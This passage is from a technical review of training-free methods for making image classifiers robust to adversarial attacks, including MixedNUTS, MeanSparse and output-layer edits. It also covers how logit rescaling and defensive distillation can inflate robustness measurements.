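Cai and colleagues explicitly excluded adversarial attacks from their tests. Natural corruptions such as fog don't depend on the network's weights, whereas an attacker looks for a new perturbation after every edit. The signatures transfer robustness to a standard network, but only against known natural corruptions, and another network had to learn that robustness first.

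### One-layer interpolation

Interpolation can also limit the damage an edit does. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, edited image classifiers to improve them on particular tasks, such as recognising vehicles on snow, and tested them on corrupted images. Nearly every edit made the networks less robust. Robustness fell less with methods that changed few weights, and the drop varied with the layer edited.

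Their own method, one-layer interpolation, is only partly training-free, because it fine-tunes a single layer by gradient descent, changing its weights from W to W', and then uses (1 − α)W + αW'. They applied it to CLIP on three tasks that CLIP does badly, two on reading digits and one on estimating distances in street scenes. For some choices of layer in each task, the method preserved more accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images than fine-tuning and interpolating the whole network did. On the digit tasks, this advantage appeared only when α was close to 1.

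If the edited layer is the output layer, the usual training loss is a convex function of its weights, so the loss at any point on the line between W and W' is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the losses at W and W'. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy, or to the loss when an earlier layer is edited.

Brown and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks either. Their method preserves the network's existing robustness. It matters here mainly as a warning that an edit made for another purpose can reduce that robustness.

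### Mixing predictions with MixedNUTS

Users can combine two networks' predictions instead of their weights, so the networks don't need matching weights or even the same architecture. *Mixing classifiers to alleviate the accuracy-robustness trade-off* proposed averaging the class probabilities of a standard and a robust network. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improves on this by first changing each network's confidence. It doesn't edit any weights, and it runs both networks on every image.

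The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. This holds even when the images they classify correctly are under attack and the ones they misclassify are not. Standard networks lack this property and are often extremely confident in the wrong answers that attacks cause.

Since the standard network's confidence is no guide under attack, MixedNUTS discards it and gives all the probability to that network's top class. The mixture is then

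(1 − α)·[1 for the standard network's choice, 0 for other classes] + α·(the robust network's probabilities),

with α between ½ and 1. When the two networks disagree, the robust network's choice wins only if its probability exceeds that of the standard network's choice by at least t = (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.8, for example, t is 0.25. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3 while the standard network chooses "dog", the mixture gives "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.44, so the answer is "dog". Had the robust network given them 0.6 and 0.2, the answer would have been "cat", by 0.48 to 0.36.

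The mixture works best if the robust network's margins are large when it is right and small when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues increase this difference by transforming the robust network's logits nonlinearly. They rescale each image's logits to have mean 0 and variance 1, add a constant c, and push low values towards zero with GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. They then raise the results to the power p, keeping their signs, and multiply them by s.

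A three-class example with c = 0, p = 4, s = 0.8 and ReLU in place of GELU shows the effect. For rescaled logits of (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), where one class is clearly ahead, the transformation gives (3.2, 0, 0) and raises the margin between the top two probabilities from 0.71 to 0.89. For (0.9, 0.5, −1.4), where the top two classes are close, it gives (0.52, 0.05, 0) and lowers the margin slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17. The transformation almost never changes the robust network's predicted class, so it matters only in the mixture.

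The method has four parameters, s, p, c and α, and sets them as follows.

1. Attack the robust network on a small set of images, and keep the attacked images that it still classifies correctly.
2. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, compute the margins on these images and find the t that a chosen share of them exceeds. The share was 98.5% for the CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet.
3. Choose the combination for which the fewest of the robust network's mistakes on unmodified images have margins above t.
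4. Set α = 1/(1 + t).

On one GPU, attacking 1,000 images took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. The search took less than ten seconds on a laptop. To shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy, the user changes the share in the second step and repeats only the search.

Bai and colleagues paired the most robust model they could verify for each dataset with a strong standard model. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than the robust model's (about 83.1% versus 75.2%), and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower (about 41.8% versus 42.7%). The attack was a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. The table gives the relative change in error rates on all three datasets, so a negative figure is an improvement.

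| Dataset | Error on unmodified images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −28.53% | +4.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | −31.72% | +1.52% |
| ImageNet | −12.14% | +2.62% |

Nine points of clean accuracy gained per point of robust accuracy lost is a far better rate than any edit to a standard model has achieved. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method from the same group that reached higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (85.21%) but only 38.72% robust accuracy. That method also needs a third network, trained to set the weight of each of the other two.

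MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy but doesn't add robustness, and robust accuracy fell slightly on every dataset. An attacker can nearly always fool the standard network, so under attack the mixture is right mainly where the robust network is right by a margin above t. The mixture also requires running a second network, which increased computation by as little as 25% when the standard network was much smaller than the robust one.

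### Blocking small variations with MeanSparse

MeanSparse needs only one network and aims to make it more robust. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training weakens fragile features without eliminating them. They look for the remnants in small variations around each feature's average value, which they expect to reveal little about the class but to be useful to an attacker.

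MeanSparse passes the training images through the network once and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel (one of the feature maps that make up a layer's output). It then inserts an operation before every activation function. This operation replaces any value within ασ of its channel's mean with μ and leaves other values unchanged. The weights stay the same, and the same α applies to the whole network. Unlike Robust Feature Inference, which removes whole directions for every image, MeanSparse removes variation in a channel only where it is small.

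The largest tests used leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard at the usual budgets. Each cell gives percentage accuracy before and after.

| Base model | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 → 93.63 | 73.71 → 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 → 95.49 | 84.97 → 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 → 75.17 | 42.67 → 44.78 |
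| ImageNet, ℓ∞, Swin-L | 78.92 → 78.86 | 59.56 → 62.12 |

Gaining 1.6 to 2.6 points of robust accuracy while losing about 0.05 points of clean accuracy is better than Robust Feature Inference achieved on models of this strength. The gains may be slightly inflated because α was chosen by its results on the test images. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, under one of AutoAttack's component attacks, robust accuracy on the test images was about 0.2 points lower when α was chosen on the training images instead.

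A larger α also removes useful information. For one ImageNet model, α = 0.25 lowered clean accuracy from 73.58% to 72.82% and raised robust accuracy under the same component attack from 52.24% to 53.92%. At α = 0.5, clean accuracy fell to 61.78% and robust accuracy to 43.06%.

Part of the gain could come from gradient masking. The output is constant inside the blocked range, so the gradient there is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They therefore also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30% at α = 0.2, so gradient masking does not explain all of the gain.

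The operation also has a weakness at the edges of the blocked range. If a channel has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.2, all values between 0 and 0.4 become 0.2. An attacker who moves a value from 0.30 to 0.35 does not change the output, but moving it from 0.39 to 0.41 makes the output jump from 0.20 to 0.41, about ten times the change in the input. The repaired networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur can have similar jumps. MeanSparse therefore offers no guarantee for individual images, and its benefit depends on how many values lie well inside the blocked range compared with how many lie near its edges.

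Using the mean as the centre may also matter less than the argument for the method implies. Amini and colleagues also tried blocking values near zero, again on a ResNet-18, and concluded that the mean was better because it preserved more clean accuracy at a given α. But at matched clean accuracy, blocking around zero is at least as robust. It gave 83.55% clean and 51.58% robust accuracy at α = 0.25, compared with 83.51% and 51.36% for blocking around the mean at α = 0.35.

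Amini and colleagues also inserted the operation before one activation function at a time. It helped most in the early layers, which supports the view that editing only the output leaves out much of what training-free changes can achieve.

MeanSparse increases a network's existing robustness. On a ResNet-18 with standard training, α = 0.35 lowered clean accuracy from 94.36% to 93.61% and had the following effect on accuracy under attack.

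| ℓ∞ budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 56.36% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 14.52% |
| 3/255 | 0.07% | 1.33% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.01% |

After the edit, an attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation, but the network still has essentially no robustness at the usual budget of 8/255. The same edit raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 49.12% to 51.36% at that budget. Amini and colleagues list this dependence on adversarial training as the method's main limitation.

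### Narrower layer inputs and smoother activations

*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) restricts layer inputs to a narrower range. The simplest way is clipping, which replaces any value outside a lower and upper limit with the nearest limit. Clipping never moves two values further apart, so unlike MeanSparse it can't amplify a perturbation, and it can't raise the network's Lipschitz constant. If the limits include every value that ordinary images produce, clean accuracy doesn't change.

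Clipping only stops attacks that push values outside the normal range. In the standard networks that Su and colleagues attacked, the features ended up near another class's average, well within that range, so clipping at that layer would leave most of the attack intact. Clipping is therefore more plausible as an addition to adversarial training, which already limits how far an attack can move the features, than as a way to make a standard model robust. Bounded ReLU, an activation function with an upper limit, is a precedent. Amini and colleagues cite it as having improved robustness in networks with ordinary training, but those networks could adapt to the limit during training.

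*Curvature Tuning* (2025) changes the activation functions themselves, using one parameter to control how sharply they bend. For example, the function x/(1 + e^(−kx)) nearly matches ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, when k is large. As k falls, the corner becomes rounder, and at k = 0 the function is the straight line x/2. The largest difference from ReLU is about 0.28/k, so at k = 10 no activation changes by more than 0.03. Smaller values of k change the network more, and its weights fit the new function less well.

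Rounder activations make class scores vary more gradually with the image, which might remove some sudden changes that an attacker can exploit. They also make gradients more useful to an attacker, so a robustness gain is less likely to come from gradient masking than it is with MeanSparse. But smoothness alone can't make a standard network robust, because at k = 0 a network of ordinary layers and activations becomes a linear classifier, which an attacker can still fool.

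For adversarially trained networks, most of the evidence on activation functions concerns choices made before training. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of six functions. Robust accuracy ranged from 46.65% to 49.12%, with ReLU at 47.77%. The best smooth function improved on ReLU by only about 1.4 points even when the network could adapt to it during training, which it cannot do if the function is changed afterwards. MeanSparse at α = 0.2 then added 1.1 to 2.8 points to each of the six networks.

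Claims that a one-parameter change makes a standard model several times more robust need particular care, because a standard model has so little robust accuracy to begin with. MeanSparse tripled a standard model's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 but left it at 0.01% at 8/255. Such a gain may be real at the smaller budget, but the model is still far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

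## Whether the weakness lies in the last layers or in the features before them

Several results so far suggest that the output layer is the wrong place to intervene. MeanSparse helped most in early layers, and when Ben Hmida and colleagues repaired a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, repairing either of the last two had almost no effect. Yet projecting the output weights of adversarially trained networks made some of them slightly more robust. Researchers disagree about whether the output layer uses good features poorly or an attack has already corrupted the features before they reach it.

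### How far an attack can move the features

The answer depends partly on how far an attack within the perturbation budget can move an image's features:

d(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

Let d(x) be the farthest that an attack of size at most ε can move the features of input x. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L, then d(x) is at most Lε. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* that no such attack can change the prediction if d(x) is smaller than the feature-space margin, which is the distance from the features of x to the decision boundary. Editing the output layer can change this margin but not d(x).

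This was tested by training new linear layers on frozen, adversarially trained feature extractors. Every image that met the condition resisted the attack. With an ImageNet extractor, almost no CIFAR-10 test image met it, and accuracy fell steeply under attack. With a CIFAR-100 extractor, an attack moved the features of CIFAR-10 images by 0.98 on average. Penalising large weights in the new layer cut the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46, but the features still moved by 0.98. The smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean that fewer predictions changed, because shrinking all the weights also shrinks every logit gap.

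Many images resisted the attack without meeting the condition, which ignores the direction in which the features move. Movement perpendicular to the weight difference w_c − w_j does no harm because it leaves the gap between classes c and j unchanged. Editing the weights can therefore improve robustness by turning them away from the directions in which attacks move the features most. Deleting the fragile feature does this in the two-feature example.

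Suppose the features of two images from different classes are 6 apart. Any flat boundary between them passes within 3 of at least one of them. If an attack can move the features by 4 in any direction, it can fool the classifier on at least one of the images, whatever W is. But if the attack can move them only at right angles to the line joining the two images, a boundary that crosses that line at its midpoint, perpendicular to it, is safe. A tilted boundary might not be safe, and if it isn't, the weakness is in the output layer.

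Showing that the weakness lies in the features requires showing that every choice of output-layer weights W would fail, not only the trained one. The clearest proof would be a pair of images from different classes that an attack can give the same feature vector, since any output layer would then misclassify at least one of them. The evidence for blaming the output layer would be a W that withstands an attack aimed at it and is more accurate than always predicting the same class.

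### Retraining one part of the network at a time

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided two ResNets and two VGGs into six modules each. They took normally trained networks, reset some modules to random weights, and adversarially trained only those modules. They also did the reverse, retraining parts of robust networks on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, they tested the networks with a 200-step PGD attack at 8/255.

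Adversarially retraining the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary images destroyed its robustness but had little effect on clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer test of a ResNet-18, the first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after seven layers. On ImageNet, where the only network tested was a ResNet-50 at 4/255, the middle modules also mattered a lot.

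They conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, agree that early layers are important, but their results are less clear-cut. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, froze its first part, then reset and retrained the rest. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

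| Frozen part | Frozen part ordinary, rest adversarial | Frozen part adversarial, rest ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.38% | 0.00% |
| First convolution and stage 1 | 43.10% | 1.43% |
| Everything up to stage 2 | 17.45% | 12.47% |
| Everything up to stage 3 | about 10% | 29.34% |
| Everything except the output layer | about 10% | 45.05% |

A network with an ordinary first stage could still become nearly as robust as a fully adversarially trained one if enough adversarially trained layers followed. A robust first stage followed by ordinary layers provided almost no robustness.

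Bakiskan and colleagues also froze the output layer and retrained everything before it, which makes five combinations in total. Each cell shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent. The bottom row is the most relevant to output edits.

| Feature extractor | Output layer | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | Adversarial | about 10, 10 | about 10, 10 |
| Ordinary, retrained | Adversarial, frozen | 94.04, 0.00 | 92.93, 0.00 |
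| Adversarial, frozen | Ordinary | 84.90, 45.05 | 81.15, 38.51 |
| Adversarial, frozen | Adversarial | 84.42, 48.06 | 79.84, 42.71 |
| Adversarial, retrained | Ordinary, frozen | 83.27, 49.08 | 80.61, 40.53 |

Robustness depended almost entirely on the feature extractor. An output layer from ordinary training lowered the ResNet's robustness by three points when the extractor couldn't adapt to it, and not at all when it could. An output layer from adversarial training did not make an ordinarily trained extractor more robust. Rebuffi and colleagues' model soups also suggest that robustness depends mainly on the extractor, since their robust and non-robust versions share an output layer.

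*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) appears to contradict this, possibly because it retrained too few layers. Starting from a standard CIFAR-10 network, adversarially training only the early layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and training later layers instead did less damage. When Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially retrained only the first convolution and stage 1 of their ResNet, clean accuracy was 17%, because the frozen layers had been trained on different inputs. When they retrained the first three stages, the network reached 78.61% clean and 45.81% robust accuracy, even though the last stage and the output layer still had their ordinary weights. Editing early layers by formula would also require changing enough of them to avoid breaking the network.

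*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that during ordinary training, shallow layers become robust to natural corruptions early on and then lose this robustness as training continues. The finding may not extend to adversarial attacks.

Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the activations of ordinary and attacked images in two dimensions. The two groups already differed after the first block of a standard ResNet-50 and hardly overlapped after the fourth. This separation could help an output edit, because if attacks push features into places that ordinary images never reach, an editor might find weights that ignore the unusual part. But Su and colleagues found that attacked features ended up close to another class's average, which would leave little unusual to ignore.

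Siddiqui and Breuel plotted activations at single positions in the image, using a method that keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Su and colleagues measured angles between final feature vectors and class averages. The output layer receives those final vectors, so Su and colleagues' result is the better guide to what editing that layer can do.

### New output layers on frozen features

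If the feature extractor determines robustness, a classifier with a new output layer should be as robust as its features allow. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* tested this by reusing extractors on new datasets and training only the last layer, on unmodified images. The resulting classifiers were attacked with 20-step PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 extractors and 5/255 for the ImageNet ones.

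| Extractor and new task | Ordinary extractor: clean, robust | Adversarially trained extractor: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 83.05%, 0.00% | 72.05%, 17.70% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.49%, 0.01% | 88.33%, 22.66% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 72.84%, 0.05% | 68.88%, 15.21% |

The ImageNet extractor came from a classifier with about 27% robust accuracy on its own task, so most of its robustness carried over to CIFAR-10. A network of the same architecture, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, reached 53.11%. The new layer can preserve the features' robustness, but it doesn't make up for features trained to resist attacks on ImageNet images rather than CIFAR-10 images.

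Other studies of frozen extractors also suggest that the weakness lies mainly in the features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that the models most vulnerable on ImageNet tended to remain the most vulnerable when given a new linear layer for a new task. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found that even when the linear layer was adversarially trained, most of the robustness came from the robust model beneath it.

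One possible exception is an extractor that is robust without adversarial training. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained linear layers on frozen features from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. On CIFAR-10, the best of these classifiers kept 60.64% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 4% under AutoAttack. With an attention layer in place of the linear one, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 56%, but the version that achieved this kept only 39.43% under PGD. AutoAttack should be the stronger test, so the higher accuracy under it suggests that neither figure is a reliable measure of robustness.

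The new layers' failure on ordinary extractors in these experiments doesn't rule out a better W. Most of the layers learned from unmodified images, so their training didn't penalize the use of fragile features.

### Where robustness sits in CLIP

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located robustness by replacing the modules of standard CLIP, from the input onwards, with those of an adversarially fine-tuned version. The modules are compatible because both versions started from the same weights.

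On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, standard CLIP's accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack at 4/255. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the rest of the network added little.

The effect of replacing deeper layers depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell mainly as the early modules were replaced. On Flowers102, which was not used for fine-tuning, both clean and robust accuracy declined as the replacement went deeper. Nie and colleagues attribute this decline to deep layers that had adapted too closely to ImageNet.

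Among the early modules, the robust embedding layer responds less to fine detail, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. The robust attention module produces almost the same output for every image. Its output for a blank white image had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for ordinary images, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

The paper's method, R-Adapt, imitates both effects. It blurs the image slightly, then mixes the output of the first attention module with a fixed set of vectors, the anchor. The training-free version obtains the anchor A by passing a white image through standard CLIP, and replaces the module's output h with 1.2A − 0.8h. This version lowered average clean accuracy over 16 datasets from 69.8% to 66.2% and raised average accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at 4/255 from 0.0% to 48.4%.

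That would be an extraordinary result for a training-free change, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. Plain PGD, usually the weaker attack, reduced accuracy to 39.2%. The blur alone raised robust accuracy on Caltech256 from zero to 57.5%. But when Jetley and colleagues removed fine detail from images by shrinking them, an attack designed for the modified network was as effective as before. Nie and colleagues don't report such an attack.

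At 4/255, their attacks also took only 2.5 points off the adversarially fine-tuned model they used for comparison. The adversarially trained ViT-B16 of Rebuffi and colleagues lost about 20 points at the same budget, although on a different task. The transplant experiment relies on similar attacks, so it is better evidence of where robustness lies than of how much there is.

### Intermediate layers that still recognise the image

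The best-known evidence that the weakness lies in the last layers comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, then trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's activations. When they attacked the network's final output with perturbations of size 8/255, most of the probes still classified the image correctly. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers.

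Probes on intermediate layers may classify attacked images correctly even when the network's output is wrong, but this doesn't show that the weakness lies in the last layers, because the attack wasn't designed to fool the probes. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a probe directly, its accuracy fell to zero at every depth they show, from the first layer to the last. Attacks on early layers mostly left middle and late layers unaffected, and attacks on middle layers mostly spared the early and late ones.

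Each depth has its own adversarial examples. The early probes still work under an attack on the final layer, but this shows only that the examples differ between depths. An edit to the output weights W couldn't use the information that survives in the earlier features, because W receives only the final ones.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to exploit the difference by combining the probes, so that an attacker would have to fool many layers at once. Their rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average. They also trained the network on several noisy, reduced versions of each image. Without adversarial training, their best combination of models reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, which would have put it among the leading robust models.

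In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked models they had trained with the released code. Under AutoAttack, the models kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. A stronger attack replaced CrossMax with a simple average, found adversarial examples for that easier target, and used them on the real model. It also averaged gradients over many runs to counter the random noise. Accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10, about what a constant classifier gets, and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

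An attacker can evidently fool many layers at the same time. The differences between layers are real, but they gave this defence little protection once the attacker took them into account.

### Adversarially training only the output layer

Freezing the feature extractor and adversarially training the output layer's weights W is the most direct way to find out what an edit to that layer could achieve. Training could also reach any weights that an edit can produce, so the result should be close to an upper limit.

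The training problem is also unusually easy because the worst-case loss is a convex function of W. The loss is convex in W for any fixed perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can when the whole network changes. The limit is still only approximate, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, the weights with the lowest loss may not have the highest accuracy, and an edit could happen to generalise better to new images.

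This combination left both of Bakiskan and colleagues' networks at random guessing. If the attacker can always make the wrong class look right, a network trained this way minimizes its worst-case loss by giving every class the same score, so it learns to ignore the image.

In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained only the last linear layer. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 2.11% to 45.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.54% to 97.28%. Taken alone, these results suggest that a better output layer can recover almost half the robustness that an ordinarily trained model lacks.

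The task had only two classes, the aeroplanes and cars of CIFAR-10. A classifier that always answered "aeroplane" would be right 50% of the time under any attack, and the trained layer did worse than that. The feature extractor was ViT-MAE, a large vision Transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, without adversarial training. The attack was a version of AutoAttack reduced to three components, because the others don't work with two classes.

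| What Liu and colleagues trained | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Reduced AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer, ordinary training | 99.54% | 32.78% | 19.14% | 2.11% |
| Output layer, adversarial training | 97.28% | 73.46% | 65.76% | 45.28% |
| Whole network, adversarial training | 99.30% | 95.96% | 95.39% | 96.41% |

The new layer learned to resist the attack it was trained against, keeping 73.46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. About a third of its apparent gain over the constant classifier disappeared with ten more steps, and the rest disappeared under AutoAttack. Unlike Bakiskan and colleagues' output layers, this one was trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, which probably kept it from losing clean accuracy altogether. When the whole network was trained, accuracy on the same two classes stayed above 95%, so the task itself wasn't the obstacle.

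Changing the input to the frozen model also worked better than changing the output layer. Liu and colleagues put a small autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each image, in front of the Transformer. They trained it to give ordinary and attacked versions of an image similar internal codes. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a normally trained output layer, this raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 1.19% to 40.31%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.56% to 79.31%. The autoencoder needs its own adversarial training, but the comparison fits the view that robustness has to be introduced before the output layer.

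### Which models have robust features to select

An output layer can favour robust features only if the extractor supplies some. Adversarially trained extractors do, so the small gains from Robust Feature Inference on those models are believable. Bakiskan and colleagues' results show roughly how much the output layer can matter. On the same adversarially trained features, an adversarially trained output layer had higher robust accuracy than an ordinarily trained one, by 3.0 points for the ResNet and 4.2 points for the VGG. However, the model being edited usually has an adversarially trained output layer already. Retraining that layer adversarially gave the ResNet a robust accuracy of 48.06%, slightly below the original 48.38%.

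Standard extractors don't appear to meet the condition at the usual perturbation budgets, where the ResNet and VGG fell to random guessing and the vision Transformer did worse than a constant classifier. They might meet it at much smaller budgets. The standard ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues tested still had 49.09% accuracy at 1/255, so some of its features must survive an attack of that size, and a better W might make more use of them.

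To settle this, someone could adversarially train only the output layer of a standard ten-class network at a series of perturbation budgets, starting below 1/255, and test each result with AutoAttack. The budget at which the best layer is no longer more accurate under attack than a constant classifier would be a practical limit for output edits on that network. Comparing an edit with the trained layer at smaller budgets would show how much of the available robustness the edit achieves.

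A second test could show whether the weakness lies in the features. Given two images x and x′ from different classes, the experimenter would use gradients to search for perturbations δ and δ′, both within the budget, that bring φ(x + δ) and φ(x′ + δ′) together. If the two feature vectors become identical, no output layer can classify both attacked images correctly. If the search fails, the features may separate the classes, or the search may have been too weak.

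## Whether the gains survive attacks designed for the edited model

Every robust accuracy in the preceding sections is the share of images on which a particular attack failed. An edit can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. The simplest such edit multiplies W and b by a large constant.

### A gain from multiplying the weights

Multiplying W and b by a positive number k multiplies every logit by k. The highest logit stays the highest for every input, perturbed or not, so clean accuracy and true robust accuracy stay exactly the same. The cross-entropy loss does change, because it depends on the size of the gaps between logits. For two classes with an original gap of g, the loss is log(1 + e^(−kg)), and its gradient with respect to the features is

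−k / (1 + e^(kg)) · (w_c − w_j).

In the two-feature example, an image with features (0.9, 0.2) has a gap of 2.8, and an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 makes the classifier mislabel it.

| k | Logit gap | Probability of the wrong class | Factor k / (1 + e^(kg)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 28 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 280 | 3 × 10⁻¹²² | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works at k = 10, however small the gradient is. At k = 100, the wrong class's probability is far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient is rounded to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the image counts as robust. Yet moving the features to (0.4, −0.3) by hand still produces the wrong answer, now with a gap of −70.

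PGD started from the unmodified image can now move only the images in the example whose original gap was below about 1. The tester would therefore report that accuracy under attack had risen from 74.9% to about 96%, although its true value was still 74.9%.

Croce and Hein did the reverse, dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 network by 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD each time. The network had seemed almost twice as robust under a cross-entropy attack as under AutoAttack. On the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

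Editing the output layer can accidentally rescale the logits. In the two-feature example, the nearest-average rule raises the average image's logit gap from 5 to about 16. A gap of that size is harmless, but the gap grows with the square of the features' length, so features ten times as long would make it a hundred times larger.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence, owed its apparent success to the same effect. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits by T before turning them into probabilities. The defender trains a teacher network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities as labels for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on those labels at the same temperature and deploys it at T = 1. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes this as essentially reconfiguring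 the network's last layer.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that dividing the logits by a temperature T inside the softmax is the same as giving an ordinary softmax smaller logits. A network trained at T = 100 therefore learns logits about a hundred times larger than usual, and the softmax no longer scales them down once the defender resets T to 1.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested defensive distillation on handwritten digits using an attack adapted to it. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature T = 100. An existing attack that changes a small number of pixels had succeeded on only 0.45% of attempts against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner modified it to divide the logits by T before computing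 the probabilities, take gradients of the probabilities, and choose pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though they note that they had tuned the changes for distilled networks.

The original attack avoided vanishing gradients by using the logits directly, but it gave every change in a logit equal weight. It could reject a pixel that raised the target class's logit from 10 to 20 because the same pixel also raised another class's logit from −40 to −20, even though the second increase has no effect on the predicted class.

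### Rounding errors in ordinary attacks

Less extreme logits also cause gradient errors. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive how large the logits should be for a cross-entropy attack. They divide all the logits by the gap between the top two and multiply them by a number t. If t is very small, the useful part of the gradient is small because the logits hardly differ. If t is large, the top probability rounds to 1 and the gradient vanishes. The useful part is largest relative to the rounding error at a value of t between these extremes.

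With two classes, their formula gives a best t of about 1.28. The attacker then works with a gap of 1.28 whether the original gap was 2.8 or 280, so multiplying W and b no longer affects the attack. With more classes, the best t depends on all the logits, and Yu and colleagues recompute it at every step.

They compared this loss with plain cross-entropy on 15 CIFAR-10 models, using 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Measured accuracy under attack fell from 79.12% to 40.12% for the model that Croce and Hein had rescaled, and by 0.6 to 3.2 points for the other 14, nearly all of which were adversarially trained. Rounding may not explain all of this, since rescaling the logits also changes how heavily the loss weights each rival class. But a measurement error of up to about three points is larger than most gains that training-free edits have shown on adversarially trained models. If an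 edit changes the scale of the logits, even a one-point gain under cross-entropy PGD could be measurement error from the attack.

Accuracy under the rescaled loss was usually within about 0.3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, with far fewer steps. On one model, however, accuracy was 47.05% under the rescaled loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack, so the rescaled loss does not replace a varied set of attacks.

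### Random weights, concealed gradients and random scores

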